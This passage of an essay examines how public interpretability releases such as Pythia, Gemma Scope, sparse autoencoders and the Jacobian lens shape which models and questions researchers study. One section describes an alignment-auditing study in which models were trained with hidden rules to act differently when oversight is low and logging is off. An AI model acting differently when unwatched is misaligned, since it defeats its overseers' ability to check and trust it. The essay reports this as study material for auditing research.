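Some models had no published score, so the team gave each one a score based on the models closest to it in size. Most of the unscored models were relatives of BERT, which Google released in 2018 for tasks such as classifying text. This method is crude, but the larger version of BERT has only about 340 million parameters, and models of that size rarely do much better than guessing on MMLU, so the estimates probably moved few papers across the 40% line.

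The sample is a bigger concern. Surveys tend to cite the papers that introduced a method, and people who invent methods often test them on small models first. A later paper that applies the same method to a much larger model is less likely to appear in the list. Some papers from early 2023 must also describe experiments from 2022, when there were fewer good open models.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reason that if most researchers did not use capable open models even when they existed, a lack of models can't be the only reason. They suggest that the engineering involved may be another, because the largest models have to run across several machines.

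This explains why few people study the largest models, but it is less convincing for the papers below the 40% line. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% and needs about 14 GB of memory, so anyone with one good graphics card could have used it. Researchers who stayed with GPT-2 after that had either very modest hardware or another reason, such as comparing their results with earlier work.

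The 40% threshold is also out of date. Google reports a score of just over 50% for Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher who switched to it from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would leave the low-scoring group while still using a small model. Repeating the survey with the same threshold would probably show great progress, even if hardly anyone had started working on large models. Comparing each paper's model with the best open model available when the work began would be more informative.

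### Newer counts

The largest newer count is in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models, with a cutoff of July 2025. Of the 3,074 separate results it extracted, 30% were for BERT. The four most common models (BERT, GPT-2 and two variants of BERT) accounted for 62%, and all four date from 2018 or 2019.

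These percentages count results rather than papers, so a paper that tests BERT on many grammatical patterns has more weight than one that tests it on a single pattern. A single large study can distort them. In one of the review's analyses, one paper supplied 77% of the scores for agreement and related patterns. Even so, the concentration on BERT is striking for a review that covers work up to mid-2025. Graichen and colleagues attribute it to BERT's early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. The count can't distinguish between these reasons, because each would lead researchers to use BERT a lot.

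The questions were also unevenly spread. Most of the research concerns word classes, agreement and other formal patterns, which existing language-processing tools make fairly easy to study, especially in English. Researchers have paid much less attention to patterns that also depend on meaning, such as what a pronoun refers to. Models tend to do worse on these, so there may be more to learn from studying them. Researchers seem to have favored the questions that were easiest to study with existing tools, although some of the neglected patterns may be hard to study even with better ones.

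Researchers can also abandon a convenient method quickly. Probing means training a small classifier to read some property of a text from a model's activations. It takes little compute and works on almost any open model. Belinkov published an influential critique of probing in 2022, and the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 that year to 11 the next. The critique may account for only part of the fall, because interest in these models was probably already declining as researchers moved to models that generate text.

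*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent count for SAEs, based on 138 studies with a cutoff in October 2026. At least 64 of these (46%) used or compared existing SAEs and made their main contribution elsewhere. The figure is a minimum because the paper reports overlapping categories rather than a single total. It includes studies using SAEs from any source, so it doesn't measure how widely Gemma Scope or any other suite is used.

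The six studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe in most detail give a rough idea of which models are popular. One uses artificial data. The other five all use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 model, and four of those also use Gemma 2. Both families had extensive public SAEs by the end of 2024. The team chose these six as illustrations, so a tally of all 138 studies might look different.

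Their yearly figures may also reflect a change in what people do with SAEs. Designing SAEs was the main focus of 5 of the 18 studies from 2024, compared with 10 of the 66 from 2026. Studies of speech and images rose from none to 11. Safety and alignment made up a similar share in both years (2 of 18 and 9 of 66). Ready-made SAEs could explain the smaller share of design work, since people can use them without designing their own. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the figures describe their selection of studies rather than the growth of the field, and 18 studies are too few to conclude much from.

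One of their cases shows how a release that covers only some layers can limit a comparison. Gurgurov and colleagues tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Averaged over 32 languages, a direction computed straight from the model's activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while a similar method based on SAE features scored 42.3. The direct method could use any of the model's 32 layers, but SAEs were available for only five. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore hesitate to attribute the whole gap to the SAEs. The restriction probably doesn't explain all of it either, because one of the five was layer 20, which Gurgurov and colleagues used for the direct method.

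### How long components take to arrive

Open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones since the NDIF survey. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that they were about four months behind. Anyone who can run the best open models can therefore study systems close to the frontier. SAEs and similar components take longer to become available, and the delay varies widely.

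| Model | Model released | Components | Components released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | Gemma Scope | July 2024 | None |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | June 2024 | Gemma Scope | July 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February and March 2026 | Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | About 2 months |
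| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | 17 months |

A company that makes both the model and the components can start work on the components before the model is public. Google released Gemma Scope on the same day as Gemma 2 2B, which no outside group could have done. But this advantage doesn't guarantee a short wait. Google took nine months to release the suite for Gemma 3, which was also a much bigger job.

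Adding Epoch AI's four months to the nine for Gemma 3 suggests that people who used Gemma Scope 2 on the day it was released were studying a model about 13 months behind the frontier. The true gap was probably larger, because Epoch AI's estimate is for the best open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody in the table covered a model of that size.

Researchers can be slow to adopt newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, describes its models as recent. It ran twelve of them through TransformerLens on a single graphics card. The newest came out in September 2024, about a year and a half before the study. The card had 48 GB of memory, and the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, needs about 18 GB for its weights. The weights of Gemma 3 12B, which Google had released a year before the study, would also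 have fitted easily.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026) uses much older language models: GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. It uses only the final checkpoint of each Pythia model, so it does not need the saved training history that makes Pythia unusual. A newer small model could probably have replaced them, but the results would then have been harder to compare with earlier work.

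Faster SAE releases would make little difference to studies like these. The delay in the table matters more to researchers who want ready-made components for a particular new model, for example because it reasons in a way older models did not.

### The reasons researchers give

Researchers often say why they chose a model, and some cite the available tools as a reason. One example is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a study of alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model pursues aims that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. It tests whether interpretability tools help an auditor when the model gives no explanation of its decisions or a false one.

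Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B's chat model, each to follow a hidden rule. One rule, for example, was to answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's decisions in other cases. The researchers write that they chose Gemma 2 2B because it allowed fast experiments and because Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer supported it.

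The team trained 720 models, so it needed a small one whatever tools existed. Tool support probably decided which small model it used, and it determined which methods the team could test without building anything. SAEs and circuit tracing, which rely on ready-made components, gave the auditors no reliable benefit. Gradient-based methods, which need no such components and measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were absent or false.

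The choice of model may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Google trained its SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the base model, whereas *Pando* used them on the chat model after training a new rule into it. Google DeepMind's tests suggest that using base-model SAEs on a chat model does only modest harm, but they don't cover the effect of the added training.

Other researchers choose a release because it has something they could not easily replace. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how parts of a model come to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words during training, which requires checkpoints like those Pythia provides. The team ran every size at 20 checkpoints, then studied two models in more depth. It chose the 14-million-parameter model, a later addition to the suite, because developing the method on it took little compute, and the 410-million-parameter model because it did the task nearly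 as well as the 12-billion-parameter one.

This is good evidence that people sometimes study small models even when they can run larger ones. The team had a laptop and access to an Nvidia DGX H200, a machine for large models. It ran the 12B model, then decided that a model about one-thirtieth of the size was good enough for the detailed work. The NDIF survey would count this as a 12B study because it records only the largest model in each paper.

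*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) makes a stronger case for small models. It tests whether "impossible" languages, which break rules that human languages follow, are harder for a language model to learn than natural ones. The researchers compare GPT-2 Small to a laboratory mouse. The model is open, so they can control its training, and it has only 124 million parameters. They argue that a much more powerful model might memorise an impossible language, which would hide any bias towards natural ones.

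They also write that well-tested results from GPT-2 Small should transfer easily to most large language models because the architecture is similar. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about memorisation. If a larger model would learn impossible languages by brute force, it would behave differently in the experiment they want to generalise. GPT-2 Small may still be the right model for showing that a preference can exist, but a researcher who wants to know about current systems would have to test those too.

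Papers also often reuse a model for continuity with earlier work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. The team kept the original models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, to check the original result, and added Llama 3.1 8B. It ran all three through TransformerLens, as the original researchers had. Replications like this keep old models in use for good reasons, and they give each new group another result to compare with its own.

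Some researchers don't use existing components. *From Insight to Action*, for example, trained its own SAE for Qwen3. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several other studies outside the best-supported models, including SAE work on Italian models, the Whisper speech-recognition model and diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. These teams seem to have chosen their subject before considering which tools were available.

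The choice of model can also suggest that a release influenced a paper, even when no one says so. Ding and colleagues used SAE features to make models refuse harmful requests, and according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Ding's team used base versions of Qwen3.5. Refusals are easier to study in chat models, but Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models, so the available SAEs may explain the choice. Another possible reason is that base models have had less safety training, which leaves more room to show that a method causes refusals.

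The reasons researchers give for their choices are limited evidence. They write them after the work is done, partly to satisfy reviewers, and "this model suits our question" sounds better than "this was the model we could run". They also explain their choice of model much more often than their choice of question. A team that gave up on a question because no tools supported it would usually have no paper in which to say so. The stated reasons therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how artifacts affect the choice of model, but very little about whether artifacts divert teams from one question to another.

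### How builders direct attention

Builders can influence the choice of question more directly by publishing lists of problems. Lieberum and colleagues included one in their 2024 report on Gemma Scope, asking, for example, whether SAEs really find the concepts a model uses, whether they help detect or fix jailbreaks, and what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They wanted practical uses of SAEs compared with fair baselines, and the Gemma Scope 2 team repeated that request.

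Research on several of these questions could make SAEs look bad, so a company that only wanted people to use its release would be unlikely to ask them. The builders also worked on such questions themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, compared classifiers based on Gemma Scope features with ones based directly on activations. They found that the apparent advantage of one kind of SAE classifier shrank when they gave the baseline an equally good way to combine information from several tokens.

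It is hard to tell how much the lists changed what researchers worked on. Many SAE studies since 2024 match an item on the Gemma Scope list, but the list is so broad that most projects with SAEs would match something. People were already asking whether SAEs beat simple baselines, for example, and someone would surely have tested this without the list. Narrow questions that hardly anyone had raised before would give better evidence. If researchers took up the ones on the list much more often than similar ones the builders left out, the list would be the likely cause.

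Courses reach people earlier than reports do. ARENA plans to move to Gemma Scope 2, so many newcomers will do their first exercises on Gemma 3, and a finished exercise is a convenient template for a first project. Teachers need a small model with dependable components because an exercise has to run quickly and give roughly the same result for every student.

Some of the people who write courses also build tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Callum McDougall for writing the NNsight tutorial in ARENA's material, and McDougall later became the lead author of the Gemma Scope 2 report. Students gain from a teacher who knows the tools this well, but it may be harder to get a tool into the course if none of its builders teach. Still, ARENA does not tie its students to one release, since NNsight works with any PyTorch model.

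Neuronpedia asks outsiders to contribute code and trained components. This probably favours work that fits the site, such as dictionaries of features with labels and example texts. A researcher with a new SAE can use the site's existing displays to show it to others, while someone with a different kind of method may have to build a display first. The site has widened what it accepts over time, and added natural language autoencoders in May 2026.

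In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, the interpretability company Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint report on Neuronpedia, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. It covers attribution graphs, including what the groups had found and which problems remained. A newcomer could learn from it in an afternoon what might otherwise take weeks of reading. In the report, most of the groups able to train the necessary transcoders together presented attribution graphs as a promising direction.

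*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) makes the most direct claim about this sort of influence, which is that private-sector teams strongly influence the direction of the field. Its authors are well placed to judge, since they include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Nanda, Bau and Biderman, who helped to build TransformerLens, NDIF and Pythia. Still, the claim is a judgement and not a measurement, and builders helped to write the paper's own list of problems.

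Non-profits and universities set agendas too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for newcomers and includes code notebooks that reproduce key findings. Most of its 27 authors work at universities, but several are at a company called Martian and one is at Anthropic. It describes six approaches to interpretability research and includes a guide to choosing between them. The chapter on extracting features, which covers SAEs and transcoders, takes up 22 of about 128 pages. The chapters on how models change during training and on tracing behaviour back to training data total 19 pages.

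Much of the work in those two chapters depends on public checkpoints or public training data, so a reader who follows them will want Pythia or OLMo rather than Gemma. The survey also discusses the risk that interpretability takes effort away from other safety work, which is a broader concern than whether SAE suites draw people away from other interpretability projects. A student who started with this survey would see more of the options than one who started with the documentation for a single release.

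Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers who already know what they want to detect start with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. To control a model's output, they suggest first trying a direction taken directly from its activations. They consider SAEs more attractive for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance, or for using one set of features for many questions.

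Part of their reasoning is that simple methods don't require training an SAE. With a public suite, users don't have to train one either, and a website that displays the features makes them easier to try than a classifier that needs labelled data. Newcomers may therefore use SAEs where a simpler method would do better. The release itself creates this bias, and builders are well placed to correct it with guidance, such as Google DeepMind's repeated requests for fair baselines.

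Guidance is also useful more broadly because newcomers know very little about which problems are open, feasible or already solved. Large teams have tried many things that failed and never published the results, so a list of problems from such a team can save months. Without one, a trainee might well pick a topic from the last paper they read, which would also concentrate research, but on less sensibly chosen topics.

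A list of problems may also be less harmful than a single promising result. In the experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, people stopped exploring when they learned that one mountain held a decent gem. Readers of a list of twenty questions can't tell from it which will lead to good results, and the list can spread them out, particularly if they can see which questions others have already taken. The risk of narrowing exploration is greater when every list comes from the same few groups, because all the lists will omit any topic that none of those groups finds interesting.

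Problem lists also go out of date. Google DeepMind has cut back its fundamental research on SAEs since it wrote the first Gemma Scope list, but newcomers who read the list in the report may not know that. NDIF and Neuronpedia update their software every few months. To keep directing beginners to useful questions, builders would have to update their problem lists as often, and mark the items that somebody has answered or that they no longer think are worth pursuing.

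## What small teams did with three releases

The history of a release can sometimes show whether researchers were already asking a question when it arrived, which a count of papers can't. Pythia, Gemma Scope and the Jacobian lens have had very different histories. Many people chose Pythia for its training record. Users of Gemma Scope put a lot of effort into testing whether SAEs work at all, and the lens is so new that people are still working out how far to trust it.

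### Memorisation before and after Pythia

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which can expose private information. Researchers were studying this well before EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) examined a filter that stops a model from producing exact copies of its training text, and found that near-copies still got through. The main experiments used GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model family. The team later repeated them on Pythia for an appendix, to test the same question on another model. Pythia produced more near-copies than GPT-Neo, and the filter worked slightly less well.

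Pythia made more difference to questions about when a model learns something during training. Biderman and colleagues compared several model families by the fewest checkpoints available for any model in the family, which was 8 for BLOOM, 30 for GPT-Neo and 154 for Pythia. They also note that most earlier studies of how models change during training used private models or private checkpoints. Pythia let people without their own training runs study these questions too.

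Before paying for a long training run, developers would like to know which passages a model will memorise, so that they can remove the sensitive ones. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), led by Biderman, tried to predict memorisation from smaller models and from early checkpoints of the same model. The team needed models of several sizes trained on the same public text in a known order. GPT-Neo's training data differed slightly between models, some BLOOM models had only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none. The team used Pythia, which it had built, but could afford to evaluate only seven checkpoints in most experiments.

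*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), from researchers at Cambridge and ETH Zurich, depended even more on the training record. A model gets better at predicting a passage after training on it, but part of that improvement comes from learning the language in general. The team therefore subtracted the improvement on passages the model had not yet seen:

memorisation = (S₁ − S₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

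S₀ and S₁ are the model's scores on some passages before and after it trained on them, and U₀ and U₁ are its scores on unseen passages at the same two checkpoints. If scores rise by 5 points on the trained passages and 3 on the unseen ones, the estimate of memorisation is 2 points. The study of engineered mice compared citations to affected and unaffected papers in the same way.

This calculation needs saved copies of the model from before and after it trained on each passage, and an exact record of the training data used in between. The team writes that it used released models because of the cost of training such models from scratch. The team found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

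The release also limited the precision of the result. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 batches apart and each batch has 1,024 passages, so the team had to treat the roughly one million passages between checkpoints as though the model had trained on them all at the same moment. For the models trained on deduplicated text, the team stopped at step 95,000 because the training text repeats after that.

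Later studies continued to use Pythia. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) measured memorisation in all eight model sizes at six checkpoints, using one or two A100 graphics cards. It found roughly three times as much memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model as in the 70-million-parameter one. It rejected OLMo, saying that OLMo has no checkpoints from different stages of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does publish them. Pythia's reputation as the standard suite for this kind of work may have discouraged a closer look at the alternatives.

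*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used Pythia more than three years after its release. It found that a large part of word-for-word memorisation happens before step 20,000, in the first seventh of training. The usual test misses much of this because it counts a passage only when the model reproduces a whole stretch of it. The new study followed individual tokens instead. The models seem to memorise text while they are still acquiring basic language ability, or even earlier. Without Pythia, few researchers outside the large laboratories could have found out when memorisation happens.

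### Circuits and repeated training runs

Pythia also let researchers study how circuits form during training. A circuit is a small part of a model, made up of MLPs and attention heads, that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. Most researchers had studied circuits only in finished models, and the few studies of how circuits develop had used toy models or small ones built for other purposes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

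One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, the team also ran the model on a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, which makes the right answer "John". The team estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the correct answer, kept the most important ones, and fed the rest activations from the corrupted version. If the model still answered "Mary", the remaining connections were enough for the task. The team looked for the smallest set that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

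The heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at similar points in models of different sizes. The models became able to do the task at the same time or just afterwards. Some heads later weakened or stopped performing their function and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Studying only the finished model would not have revealed that different heads had performed these functions earlier in training.

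"Similar points" is a fairly loose result because the checkpoints are far apart. At 2.1 million tokens a step, 2 billion tokens is about step 950 and 8 billion is about step 3,800. Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so two models could reach the same point several hundred steps apart without the checkpoints showing a difference.

Tigges and colleagues write that they could have trained their own models but preferred Pythia because it offered checkpoints at many sizes. The suite therefore saved them a lot of work but wasn't strictly necessary. They left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

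EleutherAI also trained each model in the original suite only once on each version of the data. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. If a 160-million-parameter model learns something earlier than a 70-million-parameter one, the cause may be its size or its seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 additional training runs, which bring five of the smaller sizes up to ten seeds each. Training was largely stable across seeds.

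This question also predates Pythia, as Google researchers released 25 versions of BERT with different seeds in 2021. But someone who finds a pattern in one Pythia model can now check it in nine others with the same design and set of checkpoints. The five sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters and add up to 685 million, so training each size nine more times took about an eighth of the computation that the original sixteen models needed, which is still far too much for most small teams.

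Pietro Lesci worked on both the causal study of memorisation and *PolyPythias*, so at least one of Pythia's users later became one of its builders. Pythia's influence is harder to judge because *Emergent and Predictable Memorization*, the circuit study and *PolyPythias* all have authors from EleutherAI, which built Pythia. They knew the suite well and wanted it to be useful. The causal study is better evidence that Pythia helped people who hadn't built it.

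### Gemma Scope and the tests of SAEs

Gemma Scope's builders had asked for comparisons with simpler methods. Within eight months of its release in July 2024, several teams, including one at Google DeepMind, had made these comparisons, and the results were discouraging.

People make different claims about SAEs, and a bad result for one does not settle the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four: that an SAE recovers the model's actual features, that the SAE's features match their descriptions, that they show how the model arrives at an answer, and that they are useful for some task.

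AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University published in January 2025, tested how useful SAEs are for detecting a concept in a text and for steering Gemma 2 to write about it. The team took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and compared SAEs with other methods on both tasks. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, and simple directions computed from the activations detected concepts better than SAEs did. The labels are guesses, so some features may have failed only because they didn't represent the concept on their label. The team therefore also chose features using labelled examples, but SAEs still trailed the best methods.

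Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), the source of the classifier comparison mentioned earlier. They used 113 datasets and concentrated on conditions where SAEs should have an advantage, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. SAE classifiers sometimes beat ordinary methods. But when they added SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary methods and used validation performance to choose the best method for each dataset, the results were no better overall than with the ordinary methods alone.

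Both studies needed SAEs at only a few layers, which a small team could have trained, so the release helped mainly by making their results more convincing. If a university group had trained its own SAEs and reported that they performed badly, readers could reasonably have blamed the training, but not when the SAEs came from one of the best-equipped teams in the field.

Other researchers questioned whether SAEs find the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, mostly used GPT-2 Small, so its main results didn't depend on Gemma Scope. The team found that larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones missed. They then trained a second SAE on the features of the first, and this split many of them into parts. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous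 people. These results mean that no single dictionary is the definitive list of a model's concepts, though one can still be useful.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, is more critical of SAEs. On artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. On real language models, the team compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose important parts it had fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and were also close on classification and editing. The team had to train new SAEs for this comparison, because the random parts had to be fixed before training.

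The 9% figure depends heavily on the design of the test. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment on artificial data, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when 20 could be active at once but only 23.4% when 50 could. The comparison with random SAEs is more worrying for users of a public suite because it concerns the measures that builders report for real models. Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol had found a related problem when they randomized the language model's weights instead of the SAE's. SAEs trained on random versions of Pythia models often scored about as well for interpretability as SAEs trained on the real models, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

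### Google DeepMind's change of course and the second suite

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had moved most of its effort from SAEs to other approaches. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks unlike any in the training examples. A simple classifier on the model's activations performed almost perfectly, and classifiers built from SAE features did noticeably worse. Training SAEs on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon.

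Nine months later, it released Gemma Scope 2. The team had stopped prioritizing work on improving SAEs, but other people were still using them, and a new suite would let those people study a newer model. A company can reasonably support a tool that it doesn't want to spend its own research time on. But a newcomer who saw only the size of the second release could easily have taken it as a sign that the team was confident in SAEs.

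*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), by Peng, Movva and colleagues, gives the best defence of continuing to use SAEs. The bad results mostly come from tasks in which the researcher already knows what to look for, such as harmful intent, and can collect examples of it. A classifier trained on those examples usually outperforms an SAE. An SAE makes more sense when nobody knows which concepts matter, because it produces candidates that people can check by other means. The argument doesn't resolve the problem Korznikov and colleagues raise, though, since an SAE with random parts might produce candidates that look equally plausible.

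It also supports the method in general more than it supports Gemma Scope. Some of the same researchers had used SAEs to suggest, for instance, what makes people click on a headline. They trained small SAEs on numerical summaries of the texts, so they didn't need a released suite of SAEs for a large language model.

Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used the second suite in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. He trained four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks, including refusing harmful requests, using 2,000 examples each for three of the copies. He then ran the activations through Gemma Scope 2's SAEs to see which features had changed, a question from the first Gemma Scope problem list.

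Training on a language-reasoning task hardly changed the activations at layer 22. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.960, where 1 means the same direction. The lists of SAE features changed more, with a similarity of 0.557. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of what the model represents. He also finds that safety training affects the earlier layers more than training on the other tasks does.

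The gap between those two numbers is less informative than it seems. Features have thresholds, so a small change in the activation can switch many of them on or off. Random noise of the same size might cause a similar drop, and comparing the two would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. The features may also describe the model less accurately after fine-tuning. Chopra's account of which concepts changed relies on Neuronpedia's labels, which another language model then sorted into seven groups. Karne's study showed that the labeling alone can go badly wrong.

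The suite's coverage also affected which layers Chopra studied. He used dictionaries of three sizes at layers 7, 13 and 22. The middle size, with about 65,000 features, is available only at the four layers that Google DeepMind covered most fully.

AxBench is good evidence that the open release let outsiders correct the field, since a university team used Gemma Scope to show that a popular method did worse than simply asking the model. But some of the critics had also helped build Gemma Scope. Nanda co-wrote both the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and the one by Leask and colleagues, and Rajamanoharan, another Gemma Scope author, worked on the first. Google DeepMind's stated reasons for cutting back also came largely from its own experiments. It might well have cut back even if it had never released Gemma Scope, although everyone else would then have had less reason to believe the results.

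On the other reading, free SAEs kept people working on a method that was losing its appeal. The demand that led to Gemma Scope 2 came after the first suite, and the second suite will extend that demand to newer models. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes 66 studies from 2026, so the critiques didn't end research on SAEs. But many of those studies may involve the exploration that Peng and colleagues recommend, or improve the method in response to its critics. Only some uses count as wasted effort. The clearest example would be a study that picked SAEs because they were free, for a task where the team could have trained an ordinary classifier in an afternoon.

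The evidence for correction is stronger, because it comes from studies that tested the released SAEs. Misdirected effort is also plausible, particularly among beginners, but nobody has counted the projects that used SAEs where a simpler method would have done better. Gemma Scope could have had both effects, since experts learned from it where SAEs fall short while newcomers continued to encounter SAEs as a standard tool.

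### The first months of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic invited outsiders to examine the Jacobian lens before it published the method in July 2026. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) assesses the original paper's claim that a model has a small internal workspace for the concepts it is reasoning with. The commentators include two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired that paper, four researchers who study AI consciousness, and Nanda.

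The neuroscientists influenced the paper without running experiments on the model themselves. They write that a stimulus seems either to enter consciousness fully or not at all in the brain, and they asked whether the workspace behaves the same way. Anthropic added an analysis showing that the model quickly settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input in its later layers, and another showing that it does somewhat worse at arithmetic while also representing another concept. Because Claude's activations are private, outside researchers can have this kind of influence only if Anthropic is willing to run the experiments.

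Nanda and two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, could experiment for themselves because they used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They made their lens from 25 short prompts instead of the 1,000 Anthropic used, which cut the number of backward passes by a factor of 40. Anthropic's tests suggest that ten prompts are almost as good as 1,000, and that even one gives a decent lens.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
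|---|---|
| Swap the concept that the model reports having in mind | Weak but positive effect |
| Tell the model to think about something while it does another task | Moderate success |
| Find concepts across languages, and words behind typing errors | Replicated |
| Find the concept that a text hints at | Low scores, but related words ranked well above others |
| Change the intermediate step in a two-step question | Less effective than changing the final answer |
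| Detect planning in poetry and steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result shows how a test can appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If so, replacing France with another country inside the model should change the answer. This worked on Qwen, but replacing Paris directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model represents France and Paris so similarly that changing one also changes the other. He thinks the failures with poetry and arithmetic could be due to his team's mistakes or the use of a weaker model. Outside researchers have since had other difficulties, including a failed replication on GPT-2.

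The team also found something that Anthropic had not reported. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens, including some that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The lens showed these phrases when the model read puns, crossword clues or lines of poetry with no context. When the researchers suppressed them, the model was less likely to recognise what kind of text it was reading. It normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example with the phrases suppressed, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast.

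These results are preliminary. The team used two prompts for each of three kinds of text, chose those prompts because the phrases were prominent, and picked the published examples by hand. Suppressing almost anything strongly enough can also make a model less perceptive. Still, the discovery supports the argument that access leads to ideas the builders would have missed, since a team working on Claude had no reason to look in Qwen's Chinese vocabulary.

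This project was small compared with Gemma Scope, but it had advantages that most small teams lack. Nanda leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had an advance draft from Anthropic. As a further test, his team made a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about an hour for four prompts on eight H200 graphics cards.

Other people soon made their own lenses. On 10 July, four days after Neuronpedia's demonstration launched, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that the site supported 12 models and offered ready-made lenses for 36, the largest being Llama 70B. They also asked users to contribute more.

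Separate collections appeared on Hugging Face. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, apparently by Blank, covers eight models and adds a variant that changes how the derivatives pass back through the model. *jspace lenses* covers five, and the similarly named *jspace-lenses* covers two. The last of these uses a shortcut. Instead of computing the 4,096 rows of Llama 3.1 8B's matrix J one at a time, it computes random mixtures of them. If r is a list of random +1s and −1s, then

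J = average of r(rᵀJ) over many such lists

The page lists 32 mixtures and 1,000 prompts. If that means 32 mixtures per prompt, the shortcut reduces the number of backward passes from about 4.1 million to 32,000 but adds some random error.

Several of these efforts overlap. For example, the JLence project on GitHub and *jspace-lenses* both cover a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The duplication takes little extra work and could help researchers check each other's results. But the lenses aren't interchangeable. Nanda's team used 25 prompts and measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, one of the lenses in *jspace lenses* used 100 prompts, and *jspace-lenses* used 1,000 with random mixtures. Two researchers may disagree about a model only because they used different lenses, so researchers should say which one they used.

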